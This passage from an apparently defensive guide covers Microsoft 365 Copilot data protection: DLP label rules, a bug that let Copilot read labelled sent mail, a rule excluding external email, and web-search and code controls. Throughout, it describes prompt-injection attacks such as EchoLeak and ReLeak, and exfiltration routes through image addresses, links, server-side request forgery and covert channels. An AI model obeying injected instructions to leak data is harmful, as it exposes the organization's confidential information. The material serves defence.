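Another setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, stops Office programs from sending a labelled file's content to the online services that Copilot and other features depend on. Administrators can turn it on only through PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool. Microsoft introduced it in mid-2024 and announced in May 2026 that it would cover every such service in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026). The setting also disables suggested replies, text predictions and some DLP warnings in Outlook.

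| Method | A file the employee has not opened | A file open in Word, Excel or PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|
| DLP rule for a label | Copilot may cite it but does not use the content | Most Copilot features stop working |
| Encryption without EXTRACT | Copilot may link to it but does not summarize it | Copilot is unavailable |
| BlockContentAnalysisServices | Copilot can find it but not extract the content | Copilot is unavailable |
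| Double Key Encryption | Copilot does not return it | Copilot is unavailable |

### Where the rule does not reach

Microsoft documents several gaps in the DLP rule. Microsoft's page on it still listed these in June 2026:

- The rule covers only email sent on or after 1 January 2025.
- It does not cover calendar invitations.
- DLP can't scan a file that an employee uploads into a prompt, and checks only the text that the employee types.
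- If an employee labels a file while it is open in Word, Excel or PowerPoint, the rule applies from the next time the file is opened.
- A change to a policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

The email gap is probably the most serious. Microsoft set the cut-off when it extended the rule to email in June 2025, and labelling an older message does not bring it under the rule. A chief executive with ten years in the job may have eight or more years of mail that Copilot can still use. The gap matters less each year as old messages lose their value, but an organization that can't wait would have to move or delete them.

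A calendar invitation can reveal an acquisition if it includes the agenda for a board meeting. An attacker can't easily make an employee upload a file, but once the file is in the conversation, it is part of the model's input, along with anything else Copilot retrieves. A new rule takes effect only after a four-hour delay, so it doesn't help against an attack already under way. In Cato's tests of the ReLeak file chain, the data left within eight minutes.

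Some products also don't apply DLP rules written for Copilot. Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a Teams channel, will summarize a labelled file even if a DLP rule forbids Copilot from doing so, and the only way Microsoft offers to prevent this is to turn the agent off. Labelling a whole team or site doesn't help either, because the items inside do not inherit the label.

The rule has no effect on other vendors' assistants. In tests on 18 May 2026, Microsoft gave Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise the same labelled SharePoint file, with a DLP rule in force. Copilot refused to process it, and the other three read it. Encryption was more effective. ChatGPT and Gemini could not decrypt a stored file, although Claude obtained a preview of the content. The ChatGPT and Claude add-ins for Excel summarized an open file whose label forbade copying.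 Microsoft competes with all three companies and chose the tests, but the main result is expected because the rule applies only to Copilot.

### Files stored elsewhere

Until 2026 the rule covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but Copilot can use any document an employee has open, including one on a laptop's disk, a network drive or a USB stick. An employee could therefore download a blocked file, open the copy in Word and use Copilot on it.

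The gap came from how the software looked up the label. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) explains that the Augmentation Loop, which links Office programs to Microsoft's cloud services, used a file's SharePoint or OneDrive address to find its label. A file on a laptop has no such address. Word already has the label for an open file, since it displays the label's name, so Microsoft changed the software to let Word, Excel and PowerPoint provide the label directly.

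Microsoft announced the change on 19 February 2026 and expected to finish by late April. It then moved the date twice, and *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) gives the end of June. Existing rules extend to the new locations automatically. Microsoft's main page on the rule still described the old limit in June, so administrators should test a local file before relying on the change. The change applies to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and Microsoft does not mention PDFs.

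### The files nobody labelled

A DLP rule of this kind can act only on items that have a label. When a reader asked whether the rule would look for sensitive information in unlabelled files, Birch replied that the label was the only condition it supported. This was still true a year later. In Microsoft's May 2026 tests, Copilot read an unlabelled file containing sensitive information that DLP software can recognize, such as card numbers. Microsoft has a Copilot rule that detects such information, but it checks what employees type into prompts, not what Copilot retrieves.

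Microsoft supplies a default DLP policy for Copilot. According to Microsoft, this policy checks prompts and starts in simulation mode, which only logs events. An administrator who sees it in the policy list could assume that it protects labelled files, even though it has no rule for them.

There seem to be no reliable public figures on how much company data has labels. EPC Group, a consultancy, says most organizations create and publish labels but few apply them to much of their content. It sells help with labelling, so it has an interest in finding this problem, but the pattern is plausible because a few people can set up the labels in a week, while applying them takes a decision about every file. An organization can get a better figure from its own Purview reports, which show how its labels are used.

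Even good label coverage leaves a lot exposed. Suppose a company has labelled 90 per cent of its confidential files correctly, and five of those files are relevant to an employee's question. If the unlabelled files are spread at random, the chance that at least one of the five is unlabelled is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Missing labels probably cluster in old folders and careless departments, so the risk would be much lower for some employees and much higher for others.

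A company could label every file by default, but the rule blocks only the labels it specifies. If the default is "Internal" and the rule blocks "Highly Confidential", Copilot can still use a forgotten salary list labeled "Internal". Blocking "Internal" too would protect the salary list, but it would also stop Copilot from using most of the documents the company bought it for. It makes more sense to start with the places known to hold confidential files, such as the payroll library, and give everything there a blocked label.

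### Incident CW1226324

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails correctly labeled as confidential in employees' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though their organizations had DLP rules against it. Microsoft tracked the problem as CW1226324.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 IT Pros. Microsoft issued a service alert on 3 February. The Stack, a technology news site that saw the log of alerts, reports that Microsoft identified a "code issue" and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. Few people noticed the alert until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later, which The Stack attributes to the alert's bland wording.

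The fix was still rolling out on 10 February, and on 18 February Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users. TechInformed (2026) reports that the fix had reached most affected environments by 20 February. Microsoft later told The Stack that it had deployed an update worldwide for enterprise customers.

Microsoft attributed the problem to a code error that let Copilot pick up items in those two folders despite their labels. The public incident notices did not include when the error arose, how many organizations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. It is also unclear whether the rule stopped working on 21 January or somebody only noticed the failure that day. Office 365 IT Pros called for a post-incident report to establish whether the error had always existed or came in with an update. Microsoft does not appear to have published one.

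The inbox seems to have been unaffected, but sent mail contains what an employee has told lawyers, negotiators and the board. Replies also often include the message they answer, so TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) presumes that Copilot could read incoming messages in those threads as well.

Microsoft said that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", and that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, though Copilot had not behaved as intended. The claim about access is probably true, since Copilot was summarizing employees' own sent messages and drafts. But customers had written the DLP rule to keep Copilot away from messages that employees could already read, and the rule had failed to do that. If an attacker had hijacked an employee's copilot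 during those weeks, the attacker could have reached the labelled messages. There is no report that this happened, but Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether any data had left an organization.

Critics disagreed about how much the failure meant. Tony Redmond, the lead author of Office 365 IT Pros, called it an embarrassing glitch and thought the Sent Items folder should have been easy to test. He did not conclude that labels or DLP rules were a bad idea, and his site later defended Microsoft, saying it had fixed the error promptly after acknowledging it. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist, told The Stack that most executives believe that applying a label meets their duty of care, but "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* (2026) blamed uneven enforcement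 of labels across Microsoft's products.

Redmond is right that one error does not make the rule useless, and an organization with confidential email is better off using it. But Mylonas identifies the more lasting problem, which is that the customer writes the rule but relies on Microsoft's code to read the label, find the rule and withhold the content each time. If that code fails, the rule stops working, even though the customer's settings look unchanged. DLP alerts may not help, because they depend on a rule matching something, which can't happen if the software skips the rule.

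Customers can at least test these controls themselves. An administrator could put a labelled email about an invented project in each mail folder of a test account, put labelled files about it in each place where the company stores files, and ask Copilot about the project every week. This would have exposed the January failure, which customers noticed before Microsoft acknowledged it. There may be other failures. *Copilot and DLP policy behaviours* (manojviduranga, 2026), a post on Microsoft's user forum, describes tests in which Copilot seemed to show snippets of files that a DLP rule should have blocked. Nobody replied, and a setup mistake could explain the result, but an organization could find out through regular testing whether it had the same problem.

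For the few documents that must never leak, Double Key Encryption offers protection that doesn't depend on Microsoft's code enforcing a rule correctly, because Microsoft lacks one of the keys. However, nobody can use Copilot on those documents.

Label-based rules do not keep an attacker's instructions away from the model. Copilot recognizes only labels from the employee's own organization, so an outsider's email arrives with no label these rules can match. To stop Copilot from using that email, the organization needs the separate rule for external email.

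## Keeping outsiders' email and files out of the copilot's input

Site restrictions and label rules limit what an attacker can steal by keeping the copilot away from sensitive content, which would harm the organization if it leaked. Keeping out untrusted content, meaning any text an outsider could have written, limits who can give the copilot instructions. A supplier's newsletter is untrusted but not sensitive, a board paper is sensitive but normally trusted, and a draft contract from another company's lawyers is both sensitive and untrusted.

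Labeling and blocking confidential files reduces the value of the data within Copilot's reach, but if Copilot still reads strangers' email, an attacker can take it over and steal whatever the labels missed. Excluding strangers' email makes a successful leak less likely because outsiders have a much harder time getting instructions to the model. Employees can still come across the salary list, though, if the company never corrects its permissions.

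Reddy and Gujral argue that Copilot should keep email from external senders separate from the user's internal documents, rather than exclude it, and never combine the two in one prompt. This would prevent what Ravia calls a scope violation. A copilot built this way could summarize an outsider's email or answer a question from company files, but not do both at once. Only the vendor can build this separation, so companies using the copilot can only decide whether external email reaches it at all.

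### Advice after EchoLeak

After Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak in June 2025, Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar recommended that organizations stop Copilot and similar tools from taking in external email, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim, which discovered the vulnerability, mentioned the same option in *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability* but recommended its own product for protection against this type of attack.

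In July 2025, a customer posted *How to prohibit Copilot from processing the content of all external mails* on Microsoft's user forum (esco22, 2025). The customer knew that a label could keep Copilot away from a message but had found no way to label every message from outside. The only reply suggested an automatic labelling policy that would recognize external senders and apply a label such as "External – Restricted", which would deny the VIEW and EXTRACT rights.

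Taken literally, that would have stopped employees from reading the messages too. A label without encryption, combined with a DLP rule, would have avoided the problem. Nobody in the discussion reported trying either version. The exchange suggests that the option Aim described involved more than turning on a setting.

### Microsoft's rule for external email

Microsoft released a dedicated rule in public preview in June 2026. A roadmap entry from Microsoft (2026) scheduled general availability for July 2026. Microsoft later postponed this to January 2027 and then, on 6 November, to June 2027, according to its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). Organizations that don't use preview features will therefore have waited two years since EchoLeak was disclosed. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External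 Email*, on Redmond's blog, called the long preview unusual even before the latest delay. It suggested that Microsoft might have wanted time to measure how well the rule works and fix minor problems.

The rule is off by default. To use it, an administrator creates a custom DLP policy for Copilot in Purview, sets the condition to email from external users and sets the action to stop Copilot from processing it. The service compares the sender's domain with the tenant's accepted domains, which the organization uses for its own mail. If the domain isn't among them, Copilot leaves the message out of its search, summaries and citations. This is stricter than the label rule, under which a blocked item can still appear as a citation. The employee still receives the message and can open it.

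Microsoft states that the rule does not inspect the body of the email. This helps against indirect prompt injection, because EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier through careful wording, and wording cannot affect a check that ignores the text. But the rule also treats an invoice from a long-standing supplier the same way as an attack.

The rule also applies to messages that employees have already received. When Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested it on an old message from Google about payments, Copilot could not find the message, although it remained in the inbox. This matters because an attacker's email may sit in a mailbox for months before somebody asks a question that brings it up. Microsoft does not say whether the rule, like the label rule, skips email sent before 2025, but an administrator could check by testing it on a message from before then.

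Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that the rule took days to start working after it was turned on, rather than Microsoft's stated maximum of four hours, even though Purview showed that the policy had finished synchronizing. He attributes the delay to background processing. An organization that turns on the rule only in an emergency, such as after reports of a new email attack, could remain unprotected for most of a week.

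When Asböck tested the rule in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, Copilot told the user that information had been restricted. According to Redmond's *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (2026), administrators have been able to include a link to their company's compliance page in such messages since November 2026. The page could explain why a customer's email is missing, so that employees don't report it as a fault.

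According to Microsoft's roadmap entry, the rule also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The entry does not mention agents published elsewhere, such as on a company's website, so customers should check those separately.

### An inbox summary with the rule off and on

Suppose a chief executive gets off a flight with 50 unread emails, 30 from colleagues and 20 from outside the company, and asks Copilot to summarize them. The outside emails include a complaint from the company's largest customer, a question its law firm needs answered by Friday, and an attacker's email that looks like a guide to expense claims.

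With the rule off, Copilot can draw on all 50 messages. The summary mentions the complaint and the deadline, which the chief executive needs. But the attacker's text is also in the model's input, alongside 30 internal messages. If the model follows the attacker's instructions and has a way to send data out, it can leak the contents of those messages.

With the rule on, Copilot uses only the 30 internal messages. The attacker's email cannot influence the summary or leak the internal messages, but the summary also omits the complaint and the deadline. Copilot adds a notice that the organization's policy excluded some content, and the chief executive has to read the other 20 messages in the inbox.

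A missing message does more harm when the employee asks a specific question. For example, a chief executive might ask whether a customer has accepted a new price. A colleague wrote on Tuesday that the customer was still undecided, and the customer wrote on Thursday to accept. Copilot can use only Tuesday's email, so it may report that the customer hasn't decided. That answer is out of date, but it looks reliable because it cites a genuine message. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros warns that employees may suddenly get different answers to the same question after an administrator turns on the rule.

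### Whose copilot should ignore outsiders

The rule makes the copilot less useful in some jobs than in others. If an internal accountant gets 10 per cent of their mail from outside and a sales manager gets 70 per cent, the rule hides seven times as large a share of the sales manager's mail from the copilot. It also hides the more important part, since a sales manager uses the mailbox mainly to keep track of what customers want. Recruiters, buyers and lawyers would have the same problem. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the loss, but an organization can estimate it from its own mail statistics. It can also run the policy in simulation mode, which Microsoft supports for Copilot policies, before blocking anything.

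Microsoft doesn't document a list of trusted partners for the rule, so even a law firm that has advised the company for 20 years counts as an outsider. Such a list would make the rule much less disruptive, but it would also let in an attacker who had taken over an account at the firm.

Even companies in the same group can count as outsiders. Microsoft lets an organization with up to five tenants link them so that they trust one another, but the rule checks only the accepted domains of the employee's own tenant. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros calls this surprising. If a group has kept a separate tenant for each company it bought, Copilot's answers would leave out much of its ordinary internal correspondence.

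An organization that finds the rule's drawbacks too great to apply it to everyone can limit it to the people whose data is most valuable. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros suggests covering executives with an administrative unit, a subset of the organization's accounts that can have its own administrators. But Microsoft's documentation says that Copilot DLP policies don't support administrative units. *Control 1.5 — Troubleshooting*, a guide for financial firms, agrees and warns that a rule limited this way "silently never applies". The Microsoft 365 for IT Pros article doesn't report testing its suggestion, so the other two sources are more convincing.

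Asböck explains that an administrator can also limit the rule to certain employees while setting up the policy. Copilot then excludes external email only for those employees. An administrator with authority over the whole tenant should create the policy, because a rule created by someone restricted to an administrative unit may look correct but have no effect.

Mixing groups and individuals in one policy may cause a separate problem. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* explains that a OneDrive policy listing both covers only the individuals who also belong to one of the groups. If an administrator lists the "Executives" group and adds the chief executive's assistant by name, the policy covers nobody unless the assistant belongs to that group. Microsoft describes this behaviour for OneDrive, but putting everyone into one group is safer for Copilot as well.

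The chief executive, the finance director and the heads of legal and personnel are sensible people to start with, along with any assistants who can open their mailboxes. Executives also get important mail from outside, but they often have someone to read it for them. An attacker can still email an employee the rule doesn't cover. That employee's copilot should reach less valuable data, but only if the organization has corrected its permissions, so cleaning up overshared files matters most for people outside the rule.

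### Outside text that the rule may miss

The rule depends on the sender's address, but text from outsiders can reach a copilot in many other ways. The table shows what follows from Microsoft's description of the rule.

| Where the text comes from | Does the rule exclude it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email sent directly by an outsider | Yes | The sender's domain is not an accepted domain |
| Outsider's email forwarded by a colleague | Probably not | The colleague is now the sender |
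| Email from a colleague's hijacked account | No | The sender's domain is an accepted domain |
| Calendar invitation from an outsider | Unclear | Microsoft describes the rule only for email |
| Teams chat with an outsider | Apparently not | The condition applies to email |
| File from a guest on a SharePoint site | No | Microsoft treats SharePoint as a trusted source |
| File that an employee uploads into a prompt | No | DLP cannot scan uploaded files |
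| Web page | No | The rule does not apply to web searches |

Forwarding is probably the most common of these gaps. An employee who receives a strange guide to expense claims may forward it to finance to ask whether it is genuine, or to the security team to report it. The forwarded copy comes from an internal address, so the recipient's copilot can retrieve it. A reply has the same effect if it quotes the original message. Companies could reduce this risk by giving employees a button to report suspicious email, as long as the reports go to a mailbox that nobody searches with a copilot.

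The rule has the same weakness with some automated messages. Many company websites have a contact form that emails each enquiry to staff from the company's own address. The rule would treat these emails as internal even though a stranger wrote the enquiry. Support-ticket systems and online surveys can work the same way. An administrator could have these systems send from a domain that isn't on the accepted list, so Copilot ignores their messages.

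A hijacked account is harder to deal with, because the attacker's messages really do come from inside the organization. But the rule still makes an attack harder, because the attacker first has to steal a password or trick an employee into approving a login, which is far more work than sending an email.

A calendar invitation arrives by email and then becomes a calendar entry, which Copilot can also search. The label rule doesn't cover invitations, and Microsoft doesn't say whether the external-email rule does. Until Microsoft clarifies this, customers should assume that an outsider can get text into Copilot's input by sending a meeting invitation.

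Files are a bigger gap than chats or invitations because they can hold much more text and stay in place for years. Reddy and Gujral assume in their account of EchoLeak that an attacker can send the organization documents as well as email. Microsoft's notice lists SharePoint and OneDrive among the trusted internal sources that Copilot keeps using when the rule is on. These services can also hold outsiders' files, such as a supplier's price list, an applicant's CV or a proposal that a guest uploaded to a shared project site. The rule may exclude an attachment along with the email that carried it, but once an employee saves the attachment to OneDrive, it becomes an ordinary company file.

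Customers can partly close this gap by applying Restricted Content Discovery, a control designed for sensitive content, to SharePoint sites where guests can add files, even if nothing there is confidential. They would lose Copilot's help with finding material on joint projects, and the block wouldn't cover OneDrive. It may be easier to have employees store CVs and suppliers' documents on a few dedicated sites and block those.

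Web pages need a separate decision. Microsoft's DLP rule for web searches stops a search when an employee types something like a card number into the prompt, but it does not check the pages that come back. An attacker who publishes a page on a subject that employees are likely to look up may be able to put text into Copilot's input without sending the company anything.

An organization can find out which of these gaps it has by sending itself harmless text. From a private account, an administrator could email a colleague, invite them to a meeting, message them in Teams and upload a file as a guest, using a different invented project name each time. The colleague would then ask Copilot about each project. If Copilot's answer includes details from one of these items, an attacker could get text into its input by the same route.

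### Google, Slack and Salesforce

Google's controls let administrators exclude services but not particular senders, so turning off Gmail as a source keeps out colleagues' email as well as strangers'. That is a serious loss for a company that works mainly by email, but the setting might suit one whose staff discuss most of their work in chats and documents and use email mainly with outsiders.

Slack's switch for individual channels fits the problem better. Outsiders often write in channels that a company shares with customers or suppliers, and an administrator could exclude those channels from Slack's AI while leaving internal ones available. Slack's setting for files in outside services is less useful because it sorts files by where they are stored rather than who wrote them. It would exclude a colleague's report in Google Drive but still allow a supplier's PDF posted in Slack.

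Excluding outsiders' text makes less sense for a sales assistant such as Salesforce's. The web form that Noma Security used in its attack existed to collect enquiries from strangers, and the assistant was connected to it so that employees could ask about those enquiries. A company using the assistant this way has to let the untrusted text in, but it can limit which customer records the assistant can reach or the routes by which data can leave.

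## Closing the ways out: web search, links, images and code

An attacker whose instructions reach the model still has to get the data out of the organization. Willison considers the way out the easiest of his three conditions to remove, but a copilot has several. The customer can turn off web search and connected tools, while only the vendor can decide which images a browser may load in an answer or what the vendor's own servers will fetch.

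### Who controls each exit

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes leaks through images, clickable links and tools, such as one that lets an assistant write to a public code repository. The ReLeak attacks also used generated files and code execution, and the Notion attack used web search.

| Exit | How the data leaves | What the customer can do | What the vendor can do |
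|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser requests a picture from an address that contains the data | Very little | Limit which domains can supply pictures, and stop those domains from forwarding requests |
| Link in an answer | The employee clicks an address that contains the data | Block unfamiliar sites with a web filter | Remove outside links from answers |
| Web search | The assistant puts data in a search query | Turn off web search | Limit what goes into a query |
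| Generated file | A server follows a link inside the new file | Very little | Stop its servers from following such links |
| Connected tool | The assistant passes data to an outside service | Remove the tool or limit who can use it | Require the employee's approval |
| Executed code | A program contacts an outside server | Very little in Copilot itself | Cut the program off from the network |

Microsoft also describes covert channels, which neither side can fully close while the assistant has tools. If an attacker can see whether the assistant has used a tool, each use or non-use reveals one bit. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, so 20 signals would reveal it. If the attacker could see which of 16 web pages the tool had requested, five requests would be enough, because 16⁵ is just over a million. Stealing a contract this way would take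 far too long, but an attacker could get a password or a yes-or-no answer about a merger.

### Images and links

A picture's address can hold a lot of text. Microsoft explains that an attacker can have the data encoded in base64 and put almost anywhere in the address. Base64 represents any data with a small set of ordinary characters. It uses four characters for every three bytes, so a 2,000-character address can hold about 1,500 characters of English, or roughly 250 words. An answer can also contain several pictures, each with its own address.

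Vendors limit this with a content security policy, which a website sends to the browser along with a page. The policy lists the domains from which the page may load images, scripts and other material, and the browser blocks all others. Microsoft writes the policy for Copilot's page, so customers can't remove a domain from it. The browser enforces the policy whatever the model writes, which makes it a firmer barrier than a classifier that estimates whether an email is malicious.

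However, the browser can check only its own requests, so if an approved server fetches something from another server, the browser can't see or stop that second request. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery when an attacker causes it, and Reddy and Gujral classify the Teams step in EchoLeak this way. To prevent it, the vendor has to check every service on the approved list for functions that forward requests. Microsoft missed one in Teams and later another in Bing.

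A content security policy usually doesn't stop an employee from following a link, so vendors also use software that removes outside addresses from each answer before the employee sees it. This filter has to recognize every way of writing a link, and EchoLeak succeeded partly because Microsoft's filter missed one. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips links written that way, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content. That helps, but an attacker can still describe an address in words and have the model assemble it.

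A filter can also fail because of timing. SearchLeak, the one-click attack on Copilot, relied partly on a race condition in how a page was displayed, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). In a race condition, the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. For example, a browser might request an image before the filter removes it.

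Approving a domain also means trusting whoever registers it later, as Salesforce found when one on its list expired. A customer that adds its own domains to such a list should keep the registrations current and remove unused entries.

The security company Checkmarx found that both Google's Gemini and Copilot Chat could leak data through image requests after an attacker inserted Markdown into their answers, and it suspected that most AI agents had similar problems. Google's switches for Gmail, Drive and other sources reduce the data that Gemini can put into an image address, but they don't control which images the browser loads.

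### What a company's firewall can see

A firewall can block a connection only if it crosses the company's network. When an employee clicks a link to an attacker's site, the laptop contacts that site directly, and a web filter can block the connection if the domain is unknown or only a few days old. The block can come too late if the data is in the subdomain, the part before the site's main name, because the laptop may have to look up the full name before it connects, and that lookup can reach a server the attacker runs.

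In EchoLeak, by contrast, the laptop contacted only Microsoft's Teams service, which forwarded the request. A company that decrypts its employees' web traffic could have read the attacker's address inside the longer Teams address. But it would have needed a rule for that Teams function, and the public didn't learn about the function until after Microsoft fixed the flaw.

Requests from Microsoft's own servers, as in the ReLeak file and code chains, never cross the customer's network, so stricter firewall rules there can't stop them.

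ThaiCERT warns that web filters may also miss the link that starts the SearchLeak attack, because it leads to a genuine Microsoft domain.

### What Microsoft blocks outright

Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Its injection classifiers are probabilistic, but it uses deterministic blocks where it can to stop data from leaving. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that data could leak through a Markdown image, Microsoft blocked that technique and took similar steps against others, including "the generation of certain untrusted links". It said it also protects against variants of each reported flaw.

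Microsoft published this account in July 2025, a month after the disclosure of EchoLeak. A year later, the ReLeak image chain succeeded with a variant of the same technique. The guarantee seems to cover particular routes, such as a direct request to an unapproved domain, but not every leak through an image. Microsoft also didn't specify which links it considers untrusted, so customers can't tell from its account which routes remain open.

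Microsoft states in its security documentation that it removes unnecessary ways for data to leave Copilot. The word "unnecessary" is open to wide interpretation. Customers want an assistant that can create files and run code, and Microsoft has added both.

Microsoft's researchers have also worked on FIDES, a more general block based on information-flow control. In this established technique, software tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it may go. Such a system could refuse to send confidential text to an outside address once the model had read a stranger's email, however innocent the email looked. Microsoft presented FIDES in 2025 as research rather than as a setting customers could turn on.

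### What Copilot sends to Bing

Customers have the most control over web search. When it is on, Copilot identifies parts of a prompt where web results might improve the answer and sends a query of a few words to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft says the query doesn't include whole documents or the user's or tenant's identifiers, and includes the full prompt only if the prompt is very short.

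Even a search query of a few words can reveal internal information. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee writes that the company is considering buying Fabrikam, an invented firm, and asks about its finances. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", which reveals neither the possible purchase nor the buyer. In another, an employee asks what a colleague decided about shipping a product. Copilot searches for the colleague's name, the decision and the product. That query discloses internal business and returns nothing useful, because the web has no information about the decision.

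The query can also draw on the content of a document that the employee has open in an app such as Word or mentions in the prompt. For example, if an employee asks Copilot to compare an internal clean energy strategy with Fabrikam's public position, the strategy document's main theme becomes part of the query. Microsoft says on a support page that Copilot may also use a few words from an uploaded file.

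An outsider can't normally read what people type into Bing, so an ordinary search discloses information to Microsoft rather than to an attacker. But the queries have weaker contractual protection. Microsoft's usual data protection addendum doesn't cover them, and neither do its commitments on HIPAA (the US health records law) or on keeping European customers' data in Europe. Microsoft does promise to treat the queries as confidential, and not to train foundation models on them or share them with advertisers.

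*Microsoft 365 Copilot Web Search* (Parekh, 2025) presents these promises as one of four layers of protection. A reader from a large healthcare organization replied that the meaning of a prompt still leaves Microsoft 365 even if the names don't. The objection is reasonable because a rare diagnosis combined with a small town could identify a patient without a name.

Someone who hijacks a copilot could try to misuse web search, as the researcher did with Notion's agent. With Copilot, the attacker would also need a way to see the query or to make a server follow an address in it. Turning off web search removes this possibility and keeps web pages, which anyone can write, out of the model's input. But it probably wouldn't have stopped the ReLeak image chain, because Microsoft describes the setting as a control on search queries, and in that chain Bing was fetching an image.

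### Turning off web search

Administrators control web search with a policy called "Allow web search in Copilot". Microsoft planned to introduce it in November 2024 so that customers could manage web search separately from other online features, according to Microsoft's *Manage web searches in Copilot separately from optional connected experiences* (2024). Administrators can apply it to the whole organization or to particular users and groups. It has three options:

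- Web search is on everywhere.
- Web search is off everywhere.
- Web search is off in Work mode, in which Copilot answers from company data, but on in Web mode and in Copilot Chat.

If nobody configures the policy, web search is normally on, except in the Government Community Cloud, Microsoft's service for US public bodies, where it is off by default. Employees can turn web search off for themselves, but they can't turn it on if an administrator has turned it off. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that the employee setting would cover more of Copilot.

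Parekh, who works for Microsoft, advises customers to leave web search on and use groups to limit who has it. *Copilot Admin Toggles*, an unofficial guide for financial firms, recommends turning web search off and allowing only documented exceptions. The third option is a sensible compromise for many organizations because it separates company data from the search engine, in line with Willison's reasoning. An employee who wants to research a competitor can switch to Web mode, where Copilot doesn't search the company's mail. The separation isn't complete, since the employee can still paste confidential text or upload a file.

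According to the same guide, changes to an existing policy can take up to 90 minutes to reach users, and a new policy can take up to 24 hours. The guide also lists a setting that excludes particular websites from Copilot's searches. The setting might keep out a site known to be unreliable, but an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

An organization that leaves web search on can check the queries, but only after they have been sent. Copilot Chat shows employees the exact words it sent to Bing, though only for 24 hours, and Copilot doesn't show them in Word or PowerPoint. Administrators can search a log of the queries in Purview and trace each one back to the prompt.

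### The DLP rule for web searches

Customers can also leave web search on and block it only for certain prompts. Microsoft's DLP rule scans the text an employee types for sensitive information types, such as card, passport or social security numbers. If it finds one, Copilot answers from company data without searching the web. A stricter rule makes Copilot refuse the prompt.

An organization can add its own information types. Microsoft gives the example of a company that blocks prompts containing a merger's code name. This works only if employees use the name. If the code name is "Heron" and the target is Fabrikam, the rule would not block a question about Fabrikam's debts.

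The web-search rule also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft began a preview in March 2026 and planned to complete the general release in late June, according to its *DLP to safeguard sensitive data from external web search* (2026). The rule has no effect until an administrator creates or updates a policy.

The rule mainly prevents accidents. If an employee types "Summarize this week's mail" and an attacker's email directs the model to search for a card number from another message, the rule doesn't stop the search, because the employee's prompt contains no card number. Checking the finished query would catch both this attack and employees' own mistakes, but Microsoft describes a check only on text entered directly into the prompt. Rules based on sensitivity labels help a little more. Parekh points out that they keep the content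 of blocked files out of web queries, whoever caused the search.

### What employees lose without web search

Without web search, Copilot has to answer from company data and what the model learned in training, which may be out of date. Parekh gives the example of asking for the name of Seattle's new professional hockey team. Copilot gives the current name and links to its sources when web search is on, but its answer may be old or incomplete when it is off. Microsoft's support page lists market trends, travel planning and research on competitors among the tasks that benefit most from web search.

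These are the vendor's examples, and neither source measures how often answers get worse or how much time employees lose. The loss probably varies a lot between jobs. A payroll clerk who asks about company policy may hardly notice, while a market analyst would have to do much of the research in a browser. One advantage of using the browser is that the analyst chooses the words sent to the search engine.

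An organization can estimate the effect of turning off web search from its own query log. If 5 per cent of finance's prompts lead to a web search and 60 per cent of marketing's do, it makes sense to turn it off for finance first. The log will overstate the benefit of searching, because it includes pointless queries like the one about the colleague's decision. Copilot may tell employees that web search is off and that answers could be less relevant, which at least gives them a reason to check anything recent.

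### Code and generated files

Each time Copilot's code interpreter runs a program, it starts a fresh virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and destroys it when the session ends. Microsoft also monitors the code for malicious patterns and ends the session if it finds any. Destroying the machine prevents later sessions from reading its data, but doesn't recover data that a program has already sent out. To prevent programs from sending data out, Microsoft relies on blocking all network traffic, but the ReLeak code chain got past the block.

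The interpreter originally analysed only files that someone had uploaded or attached. Microsoft's *Files found via Chat search can be now analyzed by code interpreter* (2025) extends this to files that Copilot finds through company search, so an employee can ask for a chart of last year's sales without first locating the spreadsheet. But if an attacker hijacks the session and the network block fails, a program could send out files that the employee never selected.

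Customers don't appear to have a simple way to turn off Copilot's code interpreter. Microsoft's page on the interpreter's security doesn't mention one, and *Copilot Admin Toggles* listed none in April 2026. It did list a switch for a different feature, code previews, which Microsoft says runs AI-generated code and displays the result in Copilot Pages, a shared workspace. Code previews are on by default. The guide advises most financial firms to review the setting, and those with higher-risk deployments to turn it off. Turning off code previews may not turn off the interpreter.

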